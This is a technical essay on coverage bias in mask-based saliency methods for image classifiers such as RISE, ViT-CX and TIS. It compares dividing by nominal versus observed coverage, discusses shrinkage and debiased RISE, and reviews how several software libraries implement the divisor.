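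Unequal coverage distorts their method's map less than it would distort a raw sum of scores, because the method adds up drops in score. Hiding an irrelevant region causes little or no drop, so extra windows there contribute almost nothing. But pixels that matter still get more credit if more windows cover them. The same applies to the occlusion algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023), which accepts masks from any source and adds the relative drop in score to the hidden pixels. It then divides the finished map by its total, but this scales every pixel equally, so it cannot correct for differences in coverage.

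### When many parts of the image each suffice

The coverage part of the raw sum grows with the mean score, so the bias is worst when nearly every mask scores high. Xie and colleagues attribute such cases to causal overdetermination, a term they take from *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021). An event is overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each enough on its own to produce it. The standard example in philosophy is a firing squad whose soldiers all hit the prisoner at once, each with a fatal shot.

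White and colleagues replaced segments of a diseased lung in a chest X-ray with healthy-looking ones and fitted a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each diseased segment and converts the total into a probability. With no diseased segments, the total was −4.9, a probability of disease of about 0.01. One segment, with a weight of 11.7, raised the total to 6.8 and the probability above 0.99. A second segment was also enough by itself for a prediction of disease, so hiding only one of the two would barely change the prediction.

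A simple model shows why this weakens the useful part of the raw sum. Suppose an image has $k$ separate patches, and the score is 1 if any of them is visible and 0 if all are hidden. If each patch is visible independently with probability 0.5, the mean score is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The expected score is 1 when a particular patch is visible and $1 - 2^{-(k-1)}$ when it is hidden. The covariance between the score and the patch's visibility is a quarter of the difference between these two expected scores, or $2^{-(k+1)}$.

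| Sufficient patches | Mean score | Covariance for each patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

With seven sufficient patches, the covariance is only half the standard deviation of coverage in a sample of 4,000 masks, which is as many as RISE normally uses. Chance differences in coverage would then be larger than the signal.

Feature-map masks cover pixels far more unevenly than that. For a dogsled photograph from Xie and colleagues, the raw-sum map looks almost the same as the map of pixel coverage and does not show what the model used. Rescaling for display makes this worse, because coverage takes up nearly the whole colour range. Correcting for coverage gave them a meaningful map.

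To find out how common such cases are, Xie and colleagues used ViT-B/16 to compute the mean mask score for each image in the ImageNet validation set. The mean was above 0.9 for 20.95% of the images, or about 10,500 of 50,000. They describe the average variance of the scores within those images, 0.036, as small.

That description is doubtful. A variance of 0.036 means a standard deviation of 0.19, which is large for scores that average above 0.9. Scores between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ cannot have a variance above $\mu(1 - \mu)$. The reported variance is 40% of that maximum if the mean is 0.9 (0.09) and 76% if the mean is 0.95 (0.0475). These limits are approximate because the noise adjustment can push a score slightly outside the range. For the variance to be so close to the maximum, most scores must be near 1 and a few near 0. For example, 24 masks that score 1 and one that scores 0 have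 a mean of 0.96 and a variance of 0.038.

The deviations would then be small for most masks, as Xie and colleagues' argument requires, but very large for a few, and those few provide nearly all the evidence about what the model's output depends on. The raw sum uses this evidence poorly. In the example with 25 masks, a pixel's raw sum is the number of masks that show it, minus one if the failing mask is among them. A pixel that the failing mask hides may well be important, but any pixel visible in two more masks will have a higher sum. So coverage does dominate in such images, but not because the scores hardly vary.

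A high mean score doesn't prove that an image is overdetermined. The masks in *ViT-CX* are soft, and a mask that only dims the important pixels may leave the score high even if the image has just one important region. The coverage part depends only on the mean score, so the bias is the same whichever explanation is right.

More direct evidence comes from searches for the smallest parts of an image that suffice. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) divided 5,000 ImageNet images into 49 patches each and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the full image's score when the rest was blurred. Depending on the model, it found an average of about 7 to 13 sets per image, with 5.5 to 8.8 patches in each. Many of these sets overlap. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*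 (2021) came closer to the firing squad case by allowing sets to share at most one patch, and it found more than one set for only about 30% of images.

These results also qualify Xie and colleagues' claim that overdetermination is a characteristic of vision transformers. Jiang and colleagues counted 9.5 to 11 sufficient sets per image for recent CNNs, 10 to 12.6 for transformers trained to imitate a CNN, and only 7 to 9 for ordinary transformers. But the ordinary transformers' scores fell more gradually as patches were removed. When Jiang and colleagues removed patches from the sufficient sets of Swin-T, a transformer, an average of 7,268 of the reduced sets still kept at least half the score of the full image, compared with 297 for ResNet50, a CNN. A transformer's scores can therefore stay fairly high under many masks even when few of the masks show a complete sufficient set.

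### When the bias is negligible

Unequal coverage has little effect if the coverage differences are small, the mean score is low, or the important pixels change the score a great deal. These conditions trade off against each other, as the four-pixel model with random masks at $p = 0.5$ illustrates. B's lead over the irrelevant pixel A, measured as the difference between their raw sums, increases by 0.95 when a mask shows B but not A and decreases by 0.80 when a mask shows A but not B. Other masks leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.0375 per mask, with a standard deviation of 0.62.

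After 50 masks, the standard deviation of the average is $0.62/\sqrt{50} = 0.088$, more than twice the expected lead, so B ranks above A only about two times in three. After 4,000 masks, the standard deviation falls to 0.0098, and B is almost certain to rank above A. This is why *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which uses 4,000 masks, can usually divide by $N$ alone without much harm. An effect of 0.01 instead of 0.15 would still be too small to distinguish from the noise.

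Lowering the mean score has a similar benefit. If the model's constant is 0.10 instead of 0.80, the contributions become 0.25 and −0.10, and their standard deviation falls to 0.13. B affects the score as much as before, but with 50 masks it now ranks ahead of A about 98% of the time. A real map needs a wider margin than this single comparison because it compares each important region with many irrelevant ones.

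Low mean scores may explain why coverage bias attracted little attention while most classifiers were CNNs. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing a random half of each image's regions reduced ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a transformer, kept 70%. If a CNN's score for the class is near zero under most masks, the mean score $\mu$ is close to zero, and so is the coverage part of the raw sum.

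## Dividing by coverage

Since the raw sum favours pixels that appear in many masks, a natural correction is to divide it by the number of masks that showed the pixel. RISE also divides its raw sum, and papers often treat the two operations as the same. But RISE uses the number of masks *expected* to show a pixel, which is known before the program draws a single mask:

$$\hat R(x) = \frac{S(x)}{pN} \quad \text{(nominal division)}, \qquad \bar R(x) = \frac{S(x)}{\sum_i M_i(x)} = \frac{S(x)}{N\rho(x)} \quad \text{(coverage division)}.$$

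When $p$ is the same everywhere, nominal division rescales the map without changing the ranking of the pixels. Coverage division can change the ranking because each pixel has its own divisor. The result is the coverage-divided average, which for binary masks is the mean score of the masks that showed the pixel.

The five-mask sample from the previous section shows the difference. The last column gives the exact importance, computed earlier from all 16 masks.

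| Pixel | Raw sum | Masks showing it | Nominal division (÷ 2.5) | Coverage division | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| B | 1.90 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 3.35 | 4 | 1.34 | 0.8375 | 0.875 |
| D | 0.80 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.875 |

Coverage division puts B first. It also keeps every value between the lowest and highest scores, as an average must, while nominal division gives C an impossible mean probability of 1.34. A's exact value is partly luck, since one of the two masks that show A also shows B. C and D are still too low because there are only five masks.

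If a model scores 0.9 on every masked image, the scores give no evidence about which pixels matter, so the map should be flat. Dividing by coverage gives 0.9 at every pixel. Dividing by the nominal value $p$ instead gives $0.9\,\rho(x)/p$, which is proportional to the coverage $\rho(x)$.

Nominal division has a larger effect when the mask design gives pixels different probabilities of being shown. Suppose a program places the 64 by 64 window from the previous section at random in one of its 441 positions. The window shows a central pixel with probability 64/441 and a corner pixel with probability 1/441. Dividing each raw sum by that pixel's own probability removes the centre's systematic advantage, but it does not correct for random variation in how often each pixel is shown. In 441 random placements, a given corner pixel appears once on average but has a 37% chance of never appearing.

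### How much noise each division leaves

The same choice arises in survey statistics. Suppose a pollster flips a coin to decide whether to survey each of 1,000 households and ends up with 530. Dividing their total income by the expected 500 (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator) gives a figure 6% above their actual average, while dividing by 530 (the Hájek estimator) gives the average itself. For an importance map, the masks correspond to households and their scores to incomes, and each pixel has its own survey, consisting of the masks that show it.

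The comparison is imperfect because a household's income doesn't depend on whether the pollster picks it, while a mask's score can depend on whether the mask shows the pixel. Both divisions still estimate the expected score given that the pixel is visible, but one is much more precise than the other.

Take binary masks drawn independently. Let $R$ be the expected score when pixel $x$ is visible and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scores among masks that show it. In nominal division, each mask contributes $f\,M(x)$ to the sum. The mean of this product is $pR$. Because $M(x)^2 = M(x)$ for a binary mask, the mean of its square is $p(\sigma^2 + R^2)$. Its variance is therefore $p(\sigma^2 + R^2) - p^2R^2$, and dividing by $p^2N$ gives

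$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat R(x) = \frac{\sigma^2 + (1-p)R^2}{pN}.$$

Coverage division averages the scores of the $n$ masks that actually showed the pixel, and an average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With many masks, $n$ is close to $pN$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\bar R(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{pN}.$$

The additional term in nominal division, $(1-p)R^2/(pN)$, arises because the number of masks that show the pixel is random. It depends on how high the scores are, even when they are all equal.

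For a mean score of 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.1, $p = 0.5$ and 4,000 masks, the standard error (the typical error due to sampling) is $\sqrt{0.415/2000} \approx 0.0144$ with nominal division and $\sqrt{0.01/2000} \approx 0.0022$ with coverage division. Nominal division would need 41.5 times as many masks, or 166,000, to reach the smaller error.

When scores are low, the two divisions perform about equally well. With a mean score of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, both standard errors are about 0.0011. This fits the earlier observation that coverage bias has little effect on a CNN whose scores fall close to zero under masking.

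Dividing by coverage also makes the ranking more reliable. In the four-pixel model with 50 random masks, the raw sum ranks B above the irrelevant pixel A only about two-thirds of the time. With coverage division, B's average is exactly 0.95, and A's is lower if at least one mask shows A without B. The chance that none of the 50 masks does is $0.75^{50}$, about one in 1.8 million. The ranking will be less reliable on real images, because other parts of the image also change the score and add noise to B's average.

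Nominal division does have one theoretical advantage, which is that it is unbiased: over all the samples the program could have drawn, its errors average to zero. A ratio with a random denominator is usually slightly biased. For independent binary masks, though, the bias disappears as long as at least one mask shows the pixel, because the scores of the masks that show it are a fair sample of scores with the pixel visible. For masks with intermediate values, the bias is approximately

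$$-\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[M(x)^2\,(f - R_w)\big]}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(x)]^2},$$

where $R_w$ is the weighted mean that the ratio approaches as $N$ grows. In the earlier example where B's mask value is 0, 0.5 or 1, $R_w$ is 0.925 and the bias is about $-0.017/N$. With 4,000 masks, that is about four millionths.

### The corrections in ViT-CX and TIS

*ViT-CX* (Xie et al.) corrects for coverage by dividing the raw sum by $\rho(x)$. The paper describes the result as a pixel's total divided by the number of teams (masks) it is on, which would be the coverage-divided average. But the formula divides by the share of teams, so its values are $N$ times larger. This factor is the same at every pixel, so it doesn't change the displayed map.

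The reason the correction works is visible in the two-part split of the raw sum. Dividing both parts by $\rho(x)$ gives

$$\frac{S(x)}{\rho(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i\,\frac{M_i(x)}{\rho(x)} + \mu N.$$

Dividing by coverage turns the scaled coverage map, $\mu N\rho(x)$, into the constant $\mu N$. This is still the larger part. In the five-mask sample it is 4.3, while the other part is 0.075 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.1125 for C and −0.3 for D. Rescaling for display removes the constant because it subtracts the map's lowest value from every pixel. The displayed values become 0.5 for A, 1 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D. Before the correction, C was 1 and B was 0.43.

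The division also changes the deviations, which carry the information. Before it, D's total deviation (−0.06) was higher than C's (−0.09) only because C appeared in four masks and D in one. After it, D has the lower deviation per mask.

The method of Englebert and colleagues, Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), uses coverage division on binary masks. It collects the activations from every layer of the transformer and groups them into 1,024 patterns with k-means clustering, which gathers similar items around a set number of centres. For each pattern $j$ it keeps the 98 patches with the highest values, runs the transformer on those patches alone and records the score $w_j$. The importance of patch $x$ is

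$$\text{TIS}(x) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, M_j(x)}{\sum_j M_j(x)}.$$

A value of 0.8 means that the masks containing the patch scored 0.8 on average. TIS computes one such value for each of the 196 patches and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Every mask keeps exactly half of the patches, so nominal division would use $p = 0.5$ and divide every patch's total by the same number, 512. This would leave the bias intact, because some patches may be in far more than half of the masks.

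Neither correction needs extra runs of the model. The program only has to add up the masks as it goes, which takes one more array the size of the map.

### Pixels that few masks show

Coverage division gives noisy estimates for pixels that are visible in only a few masks. The estimate for a pixel visible in $n$ masks has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1, the standard error is 0.0022 for a pixel seen 2,000 times, 0.05 for one seen four times and 0.1 for one seen once.

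D's value in the five-mask sample comes from a single mask, 0011. If the program had drawn 0101 instead, D's only mask would have shown B too, and D would have tied with B at 0.95. Such ties become likely in a larger image. Suppose 100 irrelevant pixels are each visible in only four masks, independently of one another and of B. For each pixel, there is a 1/16 chance that B is visible in all four of its masks, so about six of them would tie with B for the highest value. This is a particular problem for the pointing game, which uses only the top pixel.

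Nominal division makes the opposite mistake. It can be written as

$$\hat R(x) = \frac{n}{pN}\,\bar R(x),$$

so it multiplies the average of a rarely visible pixel by a small number and pushes the pixel towards zero. D's average of 0.80 becomes 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. A heat map made this way has few false bright spots in badly covered areas, but it would also hide a pixel there that mattered.

With soft masks, the noise in a pixel's average depends on how evenly the masks share the weight, not just on coverage. A standard measure is the effective number of masks, $(\sum_i M_i(x))^2 / \sum_i M_i(x)^2$. If 60 masks each have a value of 0.05 at a pixel, its coverage is low but its effective number is 60. If 59 masks have a value of 0.01 there and one has 0.5, that one supplies 46% of the weight, and the average is about as noisy as one over five equally weighted masks.

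A pixel that no mask shows has no average, since the formula becomes 0/0. Xie and colleagues set its value to 0. Irrelevant pixels have averages near the mean score, so 0 makes the untested pixel the least important in the map. It can also hide the differences between the other pixels when the map is rescaled for display. If the program had drawn only the four masks other than 0011, none would show D, and the averages would be 0.875 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.85 for C. Rescaling those three alone gives 0.25, 1 and 0. With D set to 0, they become 0.92, 1 and 0.89. In the heat map, A, B and C would then all look important and D would not, although no mask showed D.

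Random masks hardly ever leave a pixel with zero coverage. Even with $p = 0.1$, the chance that 1,000 masks all hide a given pixel is around $10^{-46}$. Zero coverage is more likely in TIS, where a patch is missing from every mask if it never ranks in the top half of a pattern.

Pixels that every mask shows are also a problem. Their average is the mean score over all masks, which is what an irrelevant pixel gets. No divisor can fix this, because no mask hides those pixels.

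### Shrinking towards the mean score

The standard statistical remedy for averages based on few observations is shrinkage, which pulls each average towards a common value, and pulls harder when there is less evidence. For an importance map, the natural common value is the mean score $\mu$:

$$\bar R_\lambda(x) = \frac{S(x) + \lambda\mu}{N\rho(x) + \lambda}.$$

This is the same as giving every pixel $\lambda$ extra masks that all have the mean score. A pixel that is never visible gets exactly $\mu$, so the formula needs no special rule for zero coverage. The value of a pixel visible in thousands of masked images barely changes. Neither *ViT-CX* nor TIS includes such a term.

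With $\lambda = 2$, the five-mask sample gives 0.868 for A, 0.905 for B, 0.845 for C and 0.84 for D. B stays first, with a smaller lead. In the variant where D's only mask also shows B, the mean score is 0.89. Shrinkage then breaks the tie between B and D, giving 0.926 to B, which more masks show, and 0.91 to D.

A common choice is $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true importance across pixels. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for scores and 0.02 for true importance, $\lambda$ is 25. A pixel seen 2,000 times then keeps 99% of its own average, and one seen four times keeps 14%. $\tau^2$ is unknown in practice, but the variance observed in the map minus the variance expected from noise gives a rough estimate.

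If a rarely visible pixel really is important, shrinkage will leave its value too close to the background. In a heat map, this seems better than the opposite error, since readers look at the bright spots. Shrinkage is still no substitute for more masks where the coverage is poor.

### When the masks aren't a random sample

The standard errors above assume that the program draws masks independently from a known distribution. Masks from feature maps don't meet this condition, because ViT-B/16 produces the same feature maps every time for a given image. So there is no nominal $p$ to divide by, and no larger population of masks whose mean the ratio could estimate.

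The ratio is then only the mean score of the masks used, weighted by how clearly each one shows the pixel. The algebra still holds, so equal scores still produce a flat map and the coverage part still becomes a constant. But a small standard error computed from $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ would have no clear meaning, and neither would a claim that the map has converged.

The values also depend on how many near-copies of a mask the set contains. If mask 1010, with its score of 0.80, appeared four times in the five-mask sample instead of once, A's average would fall from 0.875 to 0.83, even though the model hadn't changed. Dividing by coverage doesn't prevent this, because each copy counts as separate evidence.

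Xie and colleagues reduce the problem by merging similar masks before scoring them. They repeatedly join the closest groups until the distance between groups (1 minus cosine similarity) exceeds a threshold, then use each group's mean as one mask. They set the threshold to 0.1 for the standard transformers ViT-B and DeiT-B, and to 0.05 for Swin-B, which works on image regions at several scales. A different threshold would give different groups and therefore different averages.

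With random masks, the pixels shown alongside a given pixel vary from mask to mask, but feature maps used as masks may always show the same pixels together. Dividing by coverage cannot separate such pixels, so background can get the same value as the object it always appears with.

### What papers and software divide by

RISE does not include the correction of Xie and colleagues, at least for a finite number of masks, although they state that it does. The RISE formula of Petsiuk and colleagues divides by $N\,\mathbb{E}[M]$, and the expected mask value is $p$ at every pixel, however unevenly the drawn masks cover the image.

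Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) repeat the confusion in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which compares 13 explanation methods on eight networks. They write RISE with the same divisor, $N\,\mathbb{E}[M]$, and say that it "corrects for the frequency with which each pixel is left visible". The notation may contribute to the confusion, because $\mathbb{E}[M]$ looks like an array with a separate value for each pixel, and for random masks the observed coverage does approach it as $N$ grows. The divisor has no effect in their benchmark, because they rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before measuring it.

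The word "average" causes trouble too. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* calls the RISE map a confidence-weighted average of the masks, and the notes that Petsiuk and colleagues published with their code describe it in a similar way. An average of *masks* weighted by their scores has the total score as its divisor:

$$\frac{\sum_i f_i\,M_i(x)}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

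This is again one number for the whole image, 4.3 in the five-mask sample, and C still comes first, with 0.78. Coverage division averages the *scores*, weighted by the masks. The two methods have the same numerator, so they are easy to confuse. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* divides by $N$, so its formula is neither of them.

Software mostly follows the nominal version. In MindSpore, a machine-learning framework from Huawei, the documentation for RISE gives the sum with no divisor. The code divides by the number of masks, fixed at 6,000, and leaves out $p$.

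*Source code for rise_image*, from the explanation library DIANNA, follows the example notebook published with RISE. Its normalizing function takes the map, the number of masks and the nominal probability $p$, but not the masks, so it cannot correct for observed coverage. *RISEScoring*, from the XAITK toolkit, offers an optional correction based on debiased RISE. This correction also uses a nominal probability, which the user supplies. It is normally the one used to generate the masks, and the default is 0.

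Datumaro, a toolkit for managing datasets, uses the most unusual divisor. Its version of RISE also works with object detectors, which return boxes around the objects they find. The code counts the predictions on masked images that match the original prediction, then divides by that count times $p$. This count can be well below the number of masks because a detector may miss the object in some masked images. But the code divides the whole map by the same number and then rescales it from 0 to 1. Rescaling cancels the divisor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the user gets the rescaled raw sum.

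| Source | Divisor of the raw sum | Varies between pixels? |
|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | $N\,\mathbb{E}[M]$ | Not with uniform $p$ |
| Nishankar and colleagues | $N\,\mathbb{E}[M]$ | Not with uniform $p$ |
| *Local Additive Feature Attribution* | $Np$ | No |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* | $N$ | No |
| MindSpore (code) | $N$ | No |
| DIANNA | Based on $N$ and $p$ | No |
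| Datumaro | Matching predictions × $p$ | No |
| Xie and colleagues | $\rho(x)$ | Yes |
| Englebert and colleagues | $\sum_j M_j(x)$ | Yes |

How much this matters depends on the number of masks and on $p$. DIANNA's tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained ImageNet Model using RISE* uses 1,000 masks and $p = 0.1$ on a photograph of a bee. Each pixel should appear in about 100 masks, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so chance alone changes a pixel's raw sum by nearly a tenth, before interpolation smooths the differences. With 4,000 masks and $p = 0.5$, the change is 1.6%. The tutorial's map still highlights the bee, likely in part because hiding nine-tenths of a photograph usually leaves the score near zero, so changing the sum by a tenth makes little absolute difference.

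If the user doesn't set $p$, DIANNA chooses it automatically, which gives some indirect protection against coverage bias. It tries nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 masks each and keeps the value that makes any one class's scores vary most. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary widely only if their mean is well away from both ends. A standard deviation of 0.4, for example, requires a mean between 0.2 and 0.8. The search therefore tends to avoid settings at which nearly every mask scores high, where coverage bias is worst. It takes 900 extra runs of the model, and it may tune $p$ to a different class from the one the user wants to explain.

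DIANNA also keeps the masks and scores after computing a map, so its users can divide by coverage themselves without running the model again. MindSpore's code discards each batch of masks after adding their contributions, so it would need to keep a running total of the masks to divide by coverage. For any map already divided by $pN$, multiplying each pixel by $p/\rho(x)$ gives the coverage-divided average.

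## Subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden

Dividing by coverage makes pixels comparable, but an irrelevant pixel still gets the mean score instead of zero. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports RISE values from 0.016 to 0.023 for one photograph of a traffic sign and from 0.375 to 0.550 for another. A threshold of 0.1 would mark every pixel of the second photograph as important and no pixel of the first. Neither range indicates which pixels raise the score, which lower it and which have no effect.

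Their correction, debiased RISE, also uses the masks that hide the pixel. It takes the mean score when the pixel is visible and subtracts the mean score when it is hidden:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(x) = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(x) = 0\big].$$

In the four-pixel model, with its score of $0.80 + 0.15\,M(B)$, the eight masks that show B score 0.95 and the eight that hide it score 0.80, so B gets 0.15. Half of the masks that show A also show B, as do half of those that hide A. Both groups therefore average 0.875, and A gets 0, as do C and D. These values match the pixels' actual effects on the score. Changing the constant from 0.80 to 0.10 lowers both averages for each pixel by 0.70, so the map doesn't change.

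### Computing the difference in one pass

One set of masks is enough for both averages. The derivation of the RISE formula used the fact that, for a binary mask $m$,

$$P[M = m \mid M(x) = 1] = \frac{m(x)\,P[M = m]}{p}.$$

The same reasoning for masks that hide $x$ gives

$$P[M = m \mid M(x) = 0] = \frac{(1 - m(x))\,P[M = m]}{1 - p}.$$

Subtracting the second probability from the first and putting both fractions over a common denominator leaves $m(x)(1-p) - p(1 - m(x)) = m(x) - p$ on top. Hence

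$$\Delta(x) = \sum_m \frac{m(x) - p}{p(1-p)}\, f(I \odot m)\, P[M = m],$$

and the estimate from $N$ random masks is

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M_i(x) - p}{p(1-p)}\, f_i.$$

A program that already computes RISE only has to replace the factor $M_i(x)/p$ with this new weight. At $p = 0.5$, the weight is +2 for a mask that shows the pixel and −2 for one that hides it. At $p = 0.1$, the weights are +10 and about −1.1, because masks hide the pixel nine times as often as they show it.

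An existing RISE map needs even less work. The overall mean score $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is $p$ times the visible average plus $1 - p$ times the hidden average, which rearranges to

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{R(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]}{1 - p}.$$

The same identity links the two sampled maps, with the sample mean $\mu$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Debiased RISE therefore subtracts one number from the whole RISE map and divides by another. This cannot change the ranking of the pixels, so the deletion score, the insertion score and the pointing game result stay the same. The heat map also stays the same if the software rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The benefit appears only if the display gives zero a fixed color, such as white, with red for positive values and blue for negative ones.

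The correction also doesn't put different images on the same scale. Hatakeyama and colleagues used $p = 0.5$, so debiasing doubles the width of each range. The maps for the two traffic signs then span 0.014 and 0.35. Zero now has the same meaning in both, but no pixel in the narrower map would reach a threshold of 0.05. That seems right, because the masks changed that sign's score much less.

### What the sign means

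The difference is positive when showing the pixel raises the score on average and negative when showing it lowers the score. In the variant of the four-pixel model where D lowers the score by 0.10, RISE gave D 0.775, which looks like slightly weaker support for the class, whereas the difference gives −0.10.

In a photograph of a drum, Hatakeyama and colleagues found positive values near the drum and negative values near a heart-shaped weight. In a photograph of a suit, the necktie had negative values. This is probably because the class probabilities add up to 1, so evidence for another class lowers the probability of the class being explained. The backgrounds in their examples were close to zero, whereas the background level in the RISE maps varied from image to image. They compared the backgrounds only by eye.

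The sign of a pixel's effect is relative to the fill. With a black fill, hiding a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so its effect is zero. Covert and colleagues describe this problem with handwritten digits on a black background. The gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but methods that replace pixels with zeros cannot measure the gap's importance. Hatakeyama and colleagues also developed a version with coloured fills, which measures the effect of painting a pixel red, for example, instead of black.

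### Why irrelevant pixels get zero

Hatakeyama and colleagues prove that $\Delta(x) = 0$ whenever switching pixel $x$ on or off never changes the score. The proof pairs up the masks:

1. Take a mask $m$ that shows $x$, and let $m'$ be the same mask with $x$ hidden. Every mask that hides $x$ is the partner of exactly one mask that shows it.
2. If pixels are visible independently, the pattern of the other pixels is equally likely whether $x$ is visible or not. So $P[M = m \mid M(x) = 1] = P[M = m' \mid M(x) = 0]$.
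3. The two averages therefore give the same weight to both members of a pair, and the difference becomes

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{m:\, m(x) = 1} \big[f(I \odot m) - f(I \odot m')\big]\, P[M = m \mid M(x) = 1].$$

4. If $x$ never changes the score, every bracket is zero.

For pixel A in the four-pixel model, one such pair is 1100 and 0100, which both score 0.95. For pixel B, the two scores in each of the eight pairs differ by 0.15.

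The independence in step 2 does not hold for RISE's coarse masks, which switch all the pixels in a grid cell on or off together. Suppose A and B share a cell, and so always have the same mask value, while C and D each have their own cell. There are now eight equally likely masks.

| Pixel | Mean score when visible | Mean score when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
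| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| D | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

A has no effect on the score but gets the same value as B. The mask 1100 should be paired with 0100, but the program never draws it, because no mask separates A from B. Drawing more masks would not help. The result still holds for cells. Hiding the cell that contains A and B lowers the score by 0.15, and a cell that has no effect gets zero. Interpolation and random shifts then blur the boundaries, so neighbouring cells also share some credit. Hatakeyama and colleagues used interpolated masks in their experiments, so their proof does not strictly cover the maps they show. The result is still a good approximation for background far from the object, where a pixel's visibility is almost independent of the object's.

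Interpolation also changes the size of the values. With masks that take intermediate values, the formula converges to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, M(x))}{p(1-p)}.$$

The denominator is the variance of a binary mask value, but an interpolated mask value varies less. In the earlier example where B's mask value is 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, the variance is 1/6 instead of 1/4, so B gets 0.10 instead of 0.15. Dividing by the variance of the mask value at each pixel would restore 0.15. A pixel that has no effect on the score and is masked independently of the other pixels gets zero with either denominator.

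A pixel can have a value close to zero and still affect the classification. Hatakeyama and colleagues interpret such a value as a sign that the pixel has almost no effect, and they cite the proposition in support, but this is the converse of the proposition and it is false. Suppose the model adds 0.15 if exactly one of B and C is visible. Showing B then raises the score by 0.15 when C is hidden and lowers it by 0.15 when C is visible. The average is zero, although showing or hiding B changes every score. Overdetermined images pose a more common problem. If any one of seven patches is enough for a score of 1, each patch makes a difference only when the other six are hidden, and at $p = 0.5$ its value is 1/64, or about 0.016.

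A single signed average cannot distinguish an effect that weakens from one that sometimes reverses. An effect that vanishes in half of all contexts and one that reverses in a quarter of them both average to half their full size. Averaging the sizes without their signs doesn't solve this. Lei You's *DECAF* (2026) reports an experiment with 30 image models, trained on tasks in which the effect of an object's colour persisted, disappeared or reversed when the wall behind it changed. The average size of the models' responses was almost unrelated to how often the effect reversed, with a correlation of −0.04. A separate total for the responses that opposed the final effect had a correlation of 0.96 with how often it reversed. DECAF obtains these totals by revealing two versions of an image step by step, and a set of random masks doesn't reveal images this way.

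### Coverage bias returns with the nominal probability

The estimate $\hat\Delta$ uses the nominal $p$, not the share of masks that actually showed the pixel. Since it is only a rescaled RISE map, it inherits RISE's coverage bias in full. Splitting each score into the mean $\mu$ and a deviation $\beta_i$, as with the raw sum, gives

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i M_i(x) + \mu\,\big(\rho(x) - p\big)\right].$$

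The last term is the coverage error. It is positive where masks showed a pixel more often than planned and negative where they showed it less often. In the five-mask sample, A gets −0.32, B −0.20, C 0.96 and D −1.08. The irrelevant pixel C appears to be strong evidence for the class, and B, the only pixel that matters, appears to be evidence against it. D's value cannot be a difference between two probabilities, because such a difference is never less than −1.

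With thousands of masks, the errors are much smaller. If a model gives every masked image a score of 0.9, 4,000 binary masks at $p = 0.5$ give each pixel a spurious value with a standard deviation of 0.028. That may be tolerable in a map whose values reach 0.35, but not in one where the true effects are around 0.02. Readers may interpret the signs in a debiased map, and in the second map many of them would be due to chance.

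Coverage error caused Hatakeyama and colleagues little trouble, probably because they used 8,000 masks. If the mean scores for their two traffic signs were near the middle of the reported ranges, the error's standard deviation would have been about 3% of the map's span for both signs.

Using the observed averages removes the error:

$$\bar\Delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, M_i(x)}{\sum_i M_i(x)} - \frac{\sum_i f_i\,\big(1 - M_i(x)\big)}{\sum_i \big(1 - M_i(x)\big)}.$$

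Four masks show pixel C, and their scores average 0.8375. The one mask that hides it scores 0.95, so the difference is −0.1125. The results are 0.025 for A, 0.15 for B, −0.1125 for C and −0.075 for D. B is correct, and the other three are closer to zero. If all scores are equal, every pixel gets exactly zero, whatever its coverage.

This version is also far more precise when scores are high. With 4,000 masks at $p = 0.5$ and scores that have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for a pixel with no effect is 0.0032 using observed averages and 0.029 using the nominal formula. The nominal formula would need 82 times as many masks to be as precise.

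Subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden introduces a second denominator, which can be small. If $n_1$ masks show a pixel and $n_0$ hide it, the standard error is about $\sigma\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, so a pixel that is almost always visible has as noisy a value as one that is almost always hidden. C's value of −0.1125 depends on the single mask that hides C, which happened to show B. A pixel that every mask shows, or that none does, has no value because the masks provide no comparison for it.

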